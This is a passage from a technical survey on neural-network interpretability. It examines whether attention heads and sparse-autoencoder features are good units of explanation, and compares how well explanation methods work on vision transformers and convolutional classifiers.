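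Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and co-workers traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some of these heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers switched them off, "backup" heads that had contributed little took over some of the copying. Tan and colleagues describe the study as a standard example of how to find the heads behind a behaviour.

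Heads can be redundant. Kadem and Zheng point out that if two heads do the same job, a large effect may appear only when both are removed. Testing every pair would reveal some of these cases, but a model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs, and pairwise tests could miss jobs shared by three or more heads.

Ablating a head can also have effects unrelated to its role. Setting its output to zero may give later layers inputs that never occurred in training, and the resulting damage may look like the loss of a specific skill. Replacing the output with its average over many texts reduces this problem. Comparing the result with those of ablating other heads in the same layer also helps.

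Rivière and Trott made that comparison for their ambiguous words. They set the matrices that produce a head's queries and keys to zero, so the head could no longer select tokens by their content but still passed on values. They then measured how well the model's vectors explained the variation in people's judgments of word meanings.

For Pythia-14M, this share was normally 15%, and changing the chosen heads lowered it by about 3 percentage points more than changing the comparison heads, averaged over training. For Pythia-410M, it was normally 52%, and the difference was only 0.1 points averaged across layers and zero in the layer that best matched human judgments. The larger model's heads had more convincing attention patterns, but the model seemed to depend on them far less. Rivière and Trott suggest that several of its heads may have overlapping functions, since it has 16 times as many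 heads as the smaller model.

### Heads for colours, countries and numbers

Attention patterns are less helpful when a head's role concerns meaning rather than position or grammar. Researchers can also study such roles in CLIP, which gives an image and a matching caption similar vectors, by comparing part of an image's vector with the vectors of sentences.

Yossi Gandelsman, Alexei Efros and Jacob Steinhardt studied the heads of CLIP's image encoder. They isolated each head's contribution to the image vector and searched for a few text descriptions that accounted for most of the contribution's variation across images. For some heads, most of the descriptions concerned one property, such as shape or location.

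In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method for models that generate text. Their dictionary is the model's output matrix, which has one vector per token in the vocabulary. The method takes a head's outputs for many prompts and finds the token vector that best matches all of them together. It then subtracts what this vector explains, finds the best match for the remainder, and repeats. In the language model Mistral-7B, the top five tokens for one head were "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February".

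To score a head for a chosen concept, such as colours, the researchers measure the share of the variation in its output that the vectors of words for that concept can explain on their own. If an output is (3, 1) and the only concept vector is (1, 0), the vector explains 9 of the 10 units of squared length, or 90%. The score is evidence about what a head's output contains, and computing it doesn't require training a probe. The score could still be misleading if the word list is poor or if later layers change the output before it affects a word.

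Basile and colleagues therefore altered the highest-scoring heads and compared the effects with those of altering random heads from the same layers. Altering eight of Mistral-7B's heads (0.8% of the total) made it noticeably worse at questions whose answer was a country. Its performance on other questions declined more slowly, and altering random heads made no significant difference.

In LLaVA-NeXT, a model that generates text about images, altering 16 heads with the same method removed almost all colour words from its captions. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". A standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. When the researchers instead multiplied the outputs of 32 heads by five, the captions contained over 60% more colour words.

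These results show that a few heads can control a topic. They don't show what the model loses without those heads, because the researchers suppressed concepts by reversing the sign of each head's output instead of setting it to zero. If a head adds 2 to the score of "pink", setting its output to zero lowers the score by 2, while reversing it lowers the score by 4. Later heads might compensate for the smaller change but not for the larger one.

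Choosing heads by concept also did not always beat a simpler method, which scores each head by how strongly its output favours the concept's words. On one set of prompts designed to provoke offensive answers, altering eight heads reduced the number of toxic answers to 83% of the original with the new method and 81% with the simpler one. With 32 heads, the new method was clearly better, reducing the number to 49%, compared with 68% for the simpler method and 95% for heads chosen at random.

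Some heads may have a broader role than their label suggests. The heads that scored highest for recognising handwritten digits also mattered for recognising traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. Other heads may be polysemantic, meaning that they serve several unrelated functions, which a list of words for one concept would not reveal.

### Heads for single languages

Recent work has also looked for heads that matter for particular languages. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Focusing on Language*, studied three multilingual models: Aya-23-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. To avoid switching off Aya's 1,024 heads one by one, they estimated the effects with derivatives. Each head has a gate $m_i$, and its score for a language is

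$$\mathbb E\left[\left|m_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i}\right|\cdot\mathbb 1\!\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial m_i}<0\right)\right]$$

The average is over texts in that language, and $L$ is the model's prediction loss. The second factor is 1 if opening the gate further would reduce the loss and 0 otherwise. For example, if the gate is 1 and the derivative is −0.2, closing the gate would raise the loss by an estimated 0.2.

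For each language, the researchers selected the top 2% of heads, leaving out those that were important for every language. They switched these heads off and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average loss per token, so a lower value means better predictions. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads.

| Model and language | All heads on | Random heads off | Language's heads off |
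|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B, English | 8.18 | 8.26 | 9.57 |
| Aya-23-8B, Chinese | 8.66 | 8.94 | 14.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Indonesian | 2.98 | 3.00 | 6.47 |
| Mistral-7B, Thai | 4.35 | 4.36 | 7.70 |
| Mistral-7B, Greek | 2.73 | 2.76 | 3.41 |

The language's own heads mattered more than random ones in every case Liu and colleagues tested. But random heads are a weak control here, because the highest-scoring heads were mostly in the lower layers and the researchers do not say that they drew the random heads from the same layers. Part of the difference could come from which layers the heads were in.

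The researchers switched off each language's heads in turn and measured the effect on every language. Performance in almost every language fell most when its own heads were switched off. This comparison is better evidence that the heads are specific to a language, because the same method chose all the sets.

Some heads mattered for all languages. In Aya, switching off these shared heads, about 1% of the total, lowered the average score for summaries from 78.5 to 66.2, while switching off random heads lowered it only to 77.7. Other heads affected which language the model wrote in. Mistral often summarised Vietnamese articles in English, and wrote only 35% of the summaries in Vietnamese. Switching off 5% of the heads for English raised this to 100%. This test used only 100 articles per language.

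Naufil (2026), in *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*, switched off heads in Aya-23-8B one at a time and asked the model the same 500 questions in English and Hindi. Some heads seemed to matter only for English, some only for Hindi, and others for both or neither. But a change of one percentage point is only five answers, so some of the 384 heads tested could show small changes by chance. The experiment also covered only the last 12 of the model's 32 layers, while Liu and colleagues found the most important heads mainly in lower layers.

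## Is the attention head the right unit to explain?

Labelling each head with a task is useful only if the head does little else and few other heads share the task. Both conditions often fail, so some researchers now look for smaller units inside the attention block.

### Several heads for one fact

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) studied how language models, mainly Pythia-2.8b, complete prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of". For each head, they calculated how much its output directly raised the scores of possible answers, and how much of this came from each token the head attended to.

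Some heads, called subject heads, attend mainly to "Colosseum" and raise the scores of words connected with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads attend to "country" and raise the scores of many countries' names, whatever the subject. Suppose a subject head adds 2 to the scores of "Italy" and "Rome", and a relation head adds 2 to those of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then gains 4 and the other words gain 2 each, so the right answer gains the most although neither head singles it out. Feed-forward blocks also raise the scores of countries' names.

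Some heads, called mixed heads, attend to both the subject and the relation and combine the functions of subject heads and relation heads. One relation head mattered for questions about sports as well as countries. Subject heads also promote facts about the subject that are irrelevant to the prompt. In a prompt about which country Michael Jordan is from, one of them still raised the score for "basketball".

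The prompts were short, and the model ranked the right answer among its top ten. Chughtai and colleagues warn that dividing a head's effect among tokens may mislead in longer texts, where one token can carry information from another.

### Splitting attention outputs into features

Sparse autoencoders, the separate networks mentioned earlier that split a model's activations into simpler features, offer a way to look for several jobs in one head. They rebuild each internal vector $z$ from a large dictionary of directions, one per feature:

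$$z=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i+\varepsilon$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its strength, $b$ is a constant vector and $\varepsilon$ is the error. Strengths are never negative, and training pushes most of them to zero. People then read the texts in which a feature is strongest and try to say what they have in common.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues applied this method to every layer of GPT-2 small in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Each layer has 12 heads, and each head produces 64 numbers per token. The researchers joined these into a vector of 768 numbers before the output matrix mixed them. Every feature direction therefore has one slice of 64 numbers per head, and the slice's length as a vector indicates how much that head contributes. If three slices have lengths 3, 0.5 and 0.5 and the rest are zero, the first head's share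 is 3/(3 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 75%.

In most layers, 15 to 21 features were active at a time. Replacing a layer's real output with the rebuilt one kept 76 to 99% of the layer's benefit to the model's predictions, compared with setting the output to zero. The researchers examined 30 random features per layer and found about 80% interpretable.

For each of the model's 144 heads, they then listed the ten features with the largest share. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads. They concluded that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks.

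The researchers checked one case, head 10.2, without using the autoencoder. The head's features suggested two unrelated jobs. One was copying digits from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8" followed later by "Image 5/8". The other was predicting base64 text, the random-looking letters and digits at the end of some web links. The researchers wrote test texts for each job and switched off each head in layer 10 in turn. Switching off head 10.2 harmed the predictions most in both tests.

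This is good evidence about one head, but the 90% figure depends on people's judgment of which features are related. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed a common theme in some heads. They also looked at only ten features per head, so a head with one dominant role may have others further down the list. They therefore consider the 14 candidates only weakly supported. The ranking always returns ten features, even if a head contributes little to some of them. These errors could make the estimate too high or too low, so "about 90%" is safer than the "at least 90%" in the paper's abstract. The estimate covers only one small model.

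A head with several jobs can still be explained, since both jobs of head 10.2 are easy to describe. Features can even clarify what heads do together. Earlier researchers had found that some heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name in the previous section's sentence about Mary and John, but they couldn't say what the signal was. Kissane and colleagues found features that depended on whether the name had come before or after the word "and".

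They tested this by replacing the outputs of two attention layers at the repeated name with those computed from altered sentences. Changing the names and adding filler text, while keeping the order around "and", preserved 93% of the model's preference for the right name. Changing only "and" to "alongside" preserved 43%. The baseline was again zeroed outputs.

### Three tasks carried by two heads

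Several heads can also perform a function together. Attention superposition is the hypothesis that several heads share one attention function, while each head performs parts of several functions.

In the phrases "keep it in mind", "keep it at bay" and "keep it under wraps", a head at "in", "at" or "under" can attend back to "keep" and raise the score of the final word. But the value vector at "keep" is the same whichever word attends to it, so one head can't raise the score of only "mind" after "in" and only "bay" after "at".

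Three heads could handle one phrase each, but two are enough. Suppose that attending to "keep" makes head 1 add 2 to "mind" and 1.5 to "wraps", and makes head 2 add 2 to "bay" and 1.5 to "wraps". When a head doesn't attend to "keep", it attends to a token that adds nothing.

| Last word so far | Head 1's weight on "keep" | Head 2's weight on "keep" | Score of "mind" | Score of "bay" | Score of "wraps" |
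|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| at | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| under | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The model gives the right word the highest score every time. Head 1 contributes to two phrases, and "under wraps" needs both heads. If we switch off head 1, the model completes "keep it under" with "bay". The rule for "wraps" is that both heads attend to "keep" at once, which neither head's attention map reveals on its own. The arrangement also leaves less room for error, because after "in", "wraps" scores only 0.5 below "mind".

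*An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains that a model may use such combinations when the patterns that share a source token outnumber the heads. For this research note in the online Transformer Circuits Thread, Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Conerly of the AI company Anthropic defined several attention functions, each simple enough for one head, and trained a small model with fewer heads than functions to reproduce them all. Such experiments show that superposition can arise, but not how common it is in language models.

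### Replacing heads with smaller units

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, looked for it in trained models. They replaced each attention layer with many more units than it had heads, and trained the units to reproduce the layer's output. Each unit has queries and keys, like an ordinary head, but its value is a single number per token, so it can only add a multiple of one fixed direction to the model's vectors.

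In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replaced the 12 heads of a layer, with 64 active at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replaced 32 heads, with 128 active.

Some of the units have narrow, understandable roles. When Llama reads "36+62=", three units carry information about the first number to the last position. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

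To test the units more broadly, He and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o describe units of Pythia-160M and then predict their behaviour from the descriptions. In 24 comparisons with sparse autoencoder features, the units scored significantly higher in six, lower in three and about the same in 15.

The researchers also traced the units back to the original heads. The main text says that about 25% of the units are spread over several heads, but the appendix says about half. The appendix counts the fewest heads that together account for more than 90% of a unit. By this measure, about half the units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, and a quarter from three or more. A unit with 85% from one head and 10% from another counts as spread over two, so a lower threshold would count fewer units as spread over several heads.

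Part of this spread may come from duplication. For example, one unit makes "you" more likely when the text repeats an earlier phrase, and it draws about equally on two induction heads. These heads may do the same job, whereas the two heads in the "keep" example work only together.

The new units are not fully independent either. When He and colleagues shrank the queries and keys as they had the values, the reconstruction became much worse. So in Pythia-160M, 64 units share each set of query and key matrices, which leaves 96 separate attention patterns per layer. Most of the units were inactive, and in one test the units left about 11% of the variation in the attention output unexplained. The method also treats each layer separately, so it would miss a function that spreads over several layers.

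### When do heads specialise?

Small mathematical models can show why heads divide up their work. He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, trained a single attention layer to predict a number from examples in its prompt. Each example pairs an input with a response, and the layer must infer how the two are related.

For this task, heads work best in pairs. One head gives more weight to examples whose inputs resemble the new input, and the other to examples whose inputs differ from it. Suppose the true rule is to multiply by 3, and the prompt contains the inputs 2 and 0 with responses 6 and 0. Let the first head's score for each example be 0.1 times the product of that example's input and the new input, and the second head's score be −0.1 times the same product. For a new input of 1, the heads' weighted averages of the responses are 3.30 and 2.70. Multiplying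 their difference by 5 gives 2.99, close to the correct 3. For a new input of 2, the same calculation gives 5.92 instead of 6. Subtracting one head's average from the other's removes the overall average of the responses, which one head alone could not do.

The researchers then gave the layer two tasks at once. Each input had six numbers. The first task used the first four, and the second used the last four. With four heads, two heads specialised in each task and ignored the numbers that task didn't use. With two heads, the pair served both tasks and gave more weight to the two numbers the tasks shared. With three heads, the result varied between runs. In one run, a single head favoured similar examples for one task and acted as the subtracting head for the other, and the layer still made separate predictions for the two tasks.

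So heads grouped by task once there were at least twice as many heads as tasks. The paper's introduction puts the condition for sharing the wrong way round, with more tasks than heads, but the experiments follow the pattern described here. The factor of two arises because regression needs pairs of heads, and other problems may need a different number. The results for two tasks are experimental, with no proof for the general case.

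Even with enough heads, a layer may not end up with one feature per head. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a layer that has to find the one token that contains a signal among others that contain only noise. The signal is a mixture of hidden features that the heads must learn to recognise. At first, the heads stay alike and move together towards the average signal. Later they diverge, learning the features one after another, starting with the one that varies most.

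With ordinary softmax, the heads end up different from one another, but each responds to a combination of features. If there are two features, $a$ and $b$, that can each be positive or negative, four heads learn $a+b$, $a-b$, $-a+b$ and $-a-b$. Labelling one of these heads "the $a$ head" would leave out its dependence on $b$.

Sagitova and colleagues also tried a version of softmax that normalises all the heads together, so a head with low scores adds little to the output. With this version, heads tended to learn single features. The same difference appeared with images of handwritten digits, where ordinary softmax mixed several digits in each head and the joint version produced heads with distinct digits.

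In this model, clear labels depended on how the layer normalises its weights. But the layer averages its heads' outputs directly. A real transformer has more layers, and its value and output matrices can keep the heads' contributions separate, so its heads may specialise differently.

### Convolutional units have several jobs too

The comparison between attention heads and convolutional units depends on the convolutional units having clear tasks. Many do, but researchers had found exceptions well before they looked for clear tasks in heads.

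David Bau, Bolei Zhou and co-workers introduced Network Dissection in 2017 to label convolutional units automatically. The method marks the parts of many images where a unit's activation is in the top 0.5%, then compares them with regions that people have labelled as objects, parts, textures or colours. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area the two cover, and a score above 0.04 is enough for a label. If the method marks 100 pixels for a unit, cars occupy 100 and the two overlap in 8, the score is $8/192$, or about 0.042, so the unit counts as a car detector although 92% of the marked area contains no car.

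Network Dissection found many units that matched human concepts. Random mixtures of the units kept all the information, but far fewer of them matched a concept, so the original units were not an arbitrary choice. But the method gave each unit only its best label, so a unit that responded to both cats and cars would appear under just one of them.

InceptionV1, a convolutional image classifier, also lacks a one-to-one match between units and functions. In 2020, Chris Olah and co-workers reported that some of its units detect curves or dog heads, but that another responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They traced a car detector to earlier units for windows, car bodies and wheels, with weights that favour windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the information about cars spreads over several units that mainly respond to dogs.

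Attention heads and convolutions both often have mixed roles, so the analogy between them holds better than its users may have intended. We can't use the numbers to judge which design is more mixed, because Network Dissection kept one label per unit, while Kissane and colleagues looked for differences among ten features per head.

A head is also a much larger unit than a convolutional filter. A filter produces one number at each position, while a head in GPT-2 small produces 64, all using the same attention weights. Some of those 64 dimensions can represent digits and others web links, without superposition. A filter is therefore more comparable to a single feature of a sparse autoencoder, or to one of the small units that replaced heads in Pythia and Llama.

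### Explaining why a head attends

Attribution graphs, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, use features as their units from the start. The researchers train a replacement network in which sparse features replace the feed-forward blocks. For one prompt, they draw a graph whose nodes are the active features, the input tokens and the possible outputs. Each connection shows how much one node adds directly to another.

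To keep these contributions additive, the original method held the attention weights fixed at the values the model had computed, as frozen-weight LRP does. A graph for "keep it in mind" could show that information from "keep" raised the score of "mind", but not why the model attended to "keep". In a task such as induction, the difficult step is finding the right token, so the graph leaves out the most important part of the explanation.

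Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to explain the attention patterns themselves. Because an attention score is a dot product, it divides into contributions from pairs of features. If the vector at the attending token is a sum of features $d_a$ with strengths $f_a$, and the vector at the other token is a sum of features $e_b$ with strengths $g_b$, then

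$$q\cdot k=\sum_a\sum_b f_a\,g_b\,(d_aW^Q)\cdot(e_bW^K)$$

apart from scaling, biases and reconstruction errors. Here $W^Q$ and $W^K$ are the head's query and key matrices. Suppose a feature for prepositions has strength 2 at "in", a feature for the verb "keep" has strength 3 at "keep", and the dot product of their query and key vectors is 0.4. The pair then adds $2\times3\times0.4=2.4$ to the score.

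Kissane and colleagues had already tried a similar calculation on the Mary and John sentences. They studied one route by which information from an earlier attention layer affects a head that copies names. Across 100 prompts, eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variation in that route's contribution to the attention scores, while pairs that included a reconstruction error explained about 15%.

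Since softmax depends only on the differences between scores, the explanation also has to compare the chosen token with its competitors.

Other researchers look for the relevant parts of the queries and keys more directly. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) identify low-dimensional features that cause a head to attend to particular tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* separates the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts, some of which correspond to categories of meaning.

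These methods can still start from one head at a time. Another experiment in the Transformer Circuits Thread gives each feature its own attention pattern, which is a weighted combination of several heads' patterns. A feature might use 0.7 of one head's pattern and 0.3 of another's. This suits attention superposition better because the feature doesn't have to belong to a single head.

### Heads that remain useful units

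Some heads can still be good units to explain. He, Wang and colleagues themselves describe induction as mostly carried out by single heads. In Pythia-160M, they measured each head's contribution to induction by changing its output and following the effect through the model. The strongest head scored 4.00 and the next strongest 0.89, so one head contributed most of the induction and others contributed a little.

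Heads are also more practical to work with because they are parts of the original model, so researchers can switch one off without training anything. Features come from a second network that reproduces the first imperfectly, and another training run may divide the same activations into different features. Someone who wants to remove colour words from captions may only need to know which heads to alter, even if those heads also do other things.

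Heads and features can also be useful together. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in the same layer, 5.1 and 5.5, which looked redundant. The features that Kissane and colleagues found suggested that head 5.1 mainly continues a sequence when at least two earlier tokens match, as in "A B C … A B", while head 5.5 needs only one match.

They tested the idea on the heads themselves. In random sequences with only one matching token, head 5.1's average attention weight on the token to be copied was below 0.3, and it rose above 0.7 with longer matches. Head 5.5's weight was already about 0.7 with one matching token. They then took real texts with longer matches and changed one token so that only one matching token remained. Head 5.1's average weight fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

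## Do direct comparisons show that transformers are harder to explain?

Attention heads and convolutional units both have mixed roles, so labelling the parts isn't clearly easier in one design than in the other. To test whether transformers are harder to explain, researchers have to explain both kinds of network under the same conditions. The networks should do the same task with similar accuracy and have a similar number of parameters, because otherwise accuracy or size could account for any difference. The explanation method should be the same for both, and the measure of success shouldn't depend on how each network responds to damaged inputs. The last condition is the hardest to meet, since the usual tests of a heat map hide pixels and record how the output changes.

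### Why masking scores don't compare

Blacking out part of an image can lower a classifier's confidence whichever pixels are chosen, so a larger drop doesn't always mean a better heat map. Suppose two networks are each 90% confident in their answer. Blacking out the fifth of the image that a heat map ranks highest lowers confidence to 30% in the first network and 50% in the second, while blacking out a random fifth lowers it to 35% in the first and 85% in the second. The first network was mostly reacting to the black squares, since the choice of pixels accounts for only 5 points of its loss, compared with 35 points of the second's.

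Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found this problem in a real network. They compared ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier with 26 million parameters, with ViT-S, a vision transformer with 22 million. To remove patches of an image, they blacked them out for ResNet-50 and left out their tokens for the transformer. When they removed a random half of the patches, ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze" and "crossword puzzle", which look like patterns of black squares. The transformer's predictions stayed spread over the classes.

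They then removed the patches that LIME ranked highest and counted how often the prediction changed. On ResNet-50, four rankings changed about equally many predictions: the network's own, one from a second ResNet-50 trained from a different random start, one from the transformer, and a random one. On the transformer, its own ranking changed the most predictions, followed by a second copy's, while the ResNet's ranking and the random one had little effect. So the test distinguished a good explanation from a random one on the transformer but not on the convolutional network.

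The colour of the hidden pixels also affects the scores. Ntrougkas and colleagues mask images either before or after standardising them (subtracting the dataset's average pixel value and dividing by the standard deviation). Masking first turns a fully hidden pixel black, and masking afterwards gives it the average colour. They normally use black for convolutional networks and the average colour for transformers. In one test, they kept only the highest-ranked half of the pixels and measured the average loss of confidence. Swapping the two procedures raised this loss from 27.9% to 73.6% on ResNet-50, but only from 23.6% to 25.5% on the transformer ViT-B-16. Their method also trains on masked images, so part of the increase may come from worse heat maps. Still, a choice unrelated to attention or convolution changed ResNet-50's score far more than ViT-B-16's.

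### The same methods on three classifiers

Achtibat and colleagues partly addressed this problem by removing pixels in both orders and comparing the results. The comparison cancels out any loss of confidence that occurs regardless of which pixels are removed. The table shows the gap in average confidence between the two orders, in percentage points, calculated from the results of Ntrougkas and colleagues. A larger gap is better.

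| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 49.8 | 54.4 | 49.2 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 49.1 | 52.1 | 17.9 |
| Score-CAM | 50.9 | 49.8 | 33.0 |
| RISE | 53.3 | 56.8 | 44.0 |
| T-TAME | 55.8 | 49.5 | 55.1 |
| Chefer and colleagues | – | – | 52.2 |

Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM. Score-CAM uses late feature maps as masks and weights each one by the class score that the masked image receives. RISE weights thousands of random masks in a similar way. All four methods did worst on the transformer, though Grad-CAM did only negligibly worse there than on VGG-16. T-TAME, which Ntrougkas and colleagues designed for both kinds of network, did about as well on the transformer as on VGG-16 and better than on ResNet-50. The method that Chefer and colleagues built for transformers also did well. These results suggest that the choice of explanation method matters more than the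 design of the classifier.

RISE fits that account less well, because it uses only the network's outputs and so should not depend on its internal structure. Its result may be lower because a perturbation method gets little information from a classifier whose confidence barely changes from one mask to the next. The networks also differ in size, with about 25 million parameters in ResNet-50 and 86 million in ViT-B-16. The transformer sometimes required fewer runs. Score-CAM, for example, needed 768 forward passes for it and 2,048 for ResNet-50.

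Sun and Liò also tested one method on both designs, but their figures for the two can't be compared because the tasks and inputs are different. They added modules to ResNet-18 and BERT, trained the altered networks, and measured how much confidence fell when they removed or masked parts of the input. A larger fall is better in this test. Removing the areas that their method highlighted lowered ResNet-18's confidence by 43% on images of tissue, compared with 15% for Grad-CAM, and by 72% on images of blood cells, compared with 78% for Grad-CAM. Masking a tenth of the tokens in news articles lowered BERT's confidence by 12%, compared with 27% for SHAP. Sun and Liò suggest that BERT resists the masking because its training included mask tokens.

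### How many parts of an image does a classifier need?

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022) ran a better-controlled study, *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, which appeared at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2024. They compared 13 classifiers on the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs. All but VGG19 had between 19 and 28 million parameters, and accuracy ranged from 74.5% to 82.1%.

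The researchers divided each image into a grid of 49 patches and searched for minimal sufficient explanations. Such an explanation is a set of patches that keeps at least 90% of the network's original confidence when the rest of the image is blurred. No smaller set within it can meet that threshold. One image can have several such explanations. The researchers then removed patches from each set one at a time and counted the smaller subsets that still kept at least half of the original confidence.

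The count distinguishes two ways a network can reach a decision. Suppose a bird's head, wing and tail together are enough for the network to recognize it. If removing the tail lowers the confidence to 75% of the original, and removing the wing as well lowers it to 55%, the network is adding up evidence from all three parts, which Jiang and colleagues call compositional. If removing any one part lowers the confidence to 20%, but the feet and beak together would also be enough, the network relies on alternative sets of parts, which they call disjunctive.

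| Network | Sets per image | Patches per set | Subsets with at least half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 330 |
| ResNet50 | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet50-C2, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

The transformers Swin-T and DeiT-S have far more of these subsets than VGG19 and the ResNets. But ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network that borrows other design choices from transformers, also has many. The distilled version of DeiT-S, which was trained to imitate a convolutional network, has few even though it uses attention. So whether a network uses attention or convolution doesn't by itself determine how many subsets it has.

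Jiang and colleagues describe convolutional networks as relying on smaller sets of patches, with more alternative sets. This description fits the newer ResNets and the distilled transformers better than the older networks. VGG19 and the original ResNet50 needed about seven patches per set, nearly as many as DeiT-S, and had the fewest alternative sets.

The average subset counts also need some care, because a few images with large sets could dominate them. The number of subsets grows very quickly with the size of a set. A set of six patches has 62 smaller, non-empty subsets, and a set of 20 has more than a million.

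To find the cause, the researchers trained altered versions of ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T. Using smaller filters or attention windows reduced the number of subsets by about 40%. Also replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation reduced it by a further 78% in both networks, from 3,090 to 673 in ConvNeXt and from 4,276 to 943 in Swin. Accuracy fell by only half a point. The counts stayed high with group normalisation, which, like layer normalisation, uses the statistics of several channels within one image.

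Jiang and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets a few channels dominate because it scales each channel separately. The activations in the last block are consistent with this but don't prove it. Distillation produced a similar change without altering the normalisation, so the effect is on what the network learns.

Some of these results depend on how the researchers hid the rest of the image. When they set the hidden pixels to zero instead of blurring them, Swin-T's subset count fell from 7,268 to 1,374 and ConvNeXt-T's from 5,360 to 769, while ResNet50's fell only from 297 to 234. Transformers still had more subsets, but Swin-T then needed fewer patches per subset than ResNet50 (7.0 versus 7.7), so the claim that transformers need more patches did not hold for this pair.

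Combining many parts may not make a network harder to explain either. Finding a complete list of subsets does take longer for Swin-T, at 765 seconds per image compared with 30 for ResNet50. But if each part adds some evidence, one score per patch can describe the decision reasonably well. Parts that can substitute for each other are harder to score, as redundant words are.

### Testing a heat map on another network

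Jiang and colleagues also tested how well a heat map from one network works on another. They started from a blurred image, revealed the pixels that the map ranked highest, and measured how quickly the second network's confidence rose. A score of 0 corresponds to its confidence on the blurred image and 1 to its confidence on the original.

| Source of the heat map | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt-T | Swin-T | DeiT-S |
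|---|---|---|---|---|
| iGOS++, the network itself | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 1.01 |
| iGOS++, VGG19 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Score-CAM, the network itself | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Score-CAM, VGG19 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.76 |

iGOS++ finds a heat map by optimising a mask over the image. It did at least as well on the two transformers as on ResNet50. Its scores are high partly because it optimises something close to what the test measures, and a network that tolerates blurred images has an advantage too.

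Comparing two heat maps on the same network avoids that second problem. DeiT-S's confidence rose faster with VGG19's Score-CAM maps than with its own (scores of 0.76 and 0.66). Both scores come from DeiT-S, so the gap reflects poor maps from Score-CAM, not a difference in how networks tolerate damage. The same happened on ConvNeXt-T, so a method that builds on late feature maps can also fail on a convolutional network. With iGOS++, every network's own maps worked best for it.

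### What can people tell about single units?

Heat maps explain individual predictions. To test explanations of what a component does, researchers can ask people, which avoids using damaged inputs. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested 767 units from nine image models. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then had to say which of two new images activated it more. Guessing would be right half the time.

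When the examples were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every model. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer scored below GoogLeNet, the oldest network in the test, but most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that none of the differences mattered in practice. Since ConvNeXt is convolutional, even a real drop in the newer models' scores would not be evidence that attention was the cause.

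An accuracy of 80% doesn't mean that people understood the units well, because the two new images were the most extreme ones available. Accuracy fell sharply when the researchers used less extreme images for two of the ResNets. Synthetic images, which an algorithm optimises to activate a unit, helped less than photographs in every model tested. The researchers left transformers out of this test because there was no generally accepted way to make synthetic images for them. So here too, part of the difficulty was that the tools came from convolutional networks.

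In the transformers, the study covered only units in the feed-forward blocks and left out attention heads, which is a large gap for this comparison. It also tested units one at a time, although a feature may be spread over several. The models weren't matched in size (6.8 to 89 million parameters) or accuracy (about 60% to 85%).

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to deal with the problem of spread-out features. It asks people to predict where in a new image a feature will be active and to describe what the feature represents. From 13,400 responses by 377 participants, the paper concludes that the features of DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, four widely reused vision models, are harder to understand than those of ordinary classifiers of the same size. A model's performance on other tasks made no difference to how understandable its features were. All six models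 are transformers, so the study can't compare transformers with convolutional networks. But it shows that transformers of similar size can differ in how understandable they are, so it is risky to generalize from one transformer to all of them.

### Leaving patches out

It is easier to test a vision transformer than a convolutional network by hiding parts of an image. A convolution slides over a complete grid, so the researcher has to fill the hidden region with something. A standard vision transformer takes a set of tokens, each marked with its position, and can run on fewer of them, so the researcher can leave out the tokens for that region.

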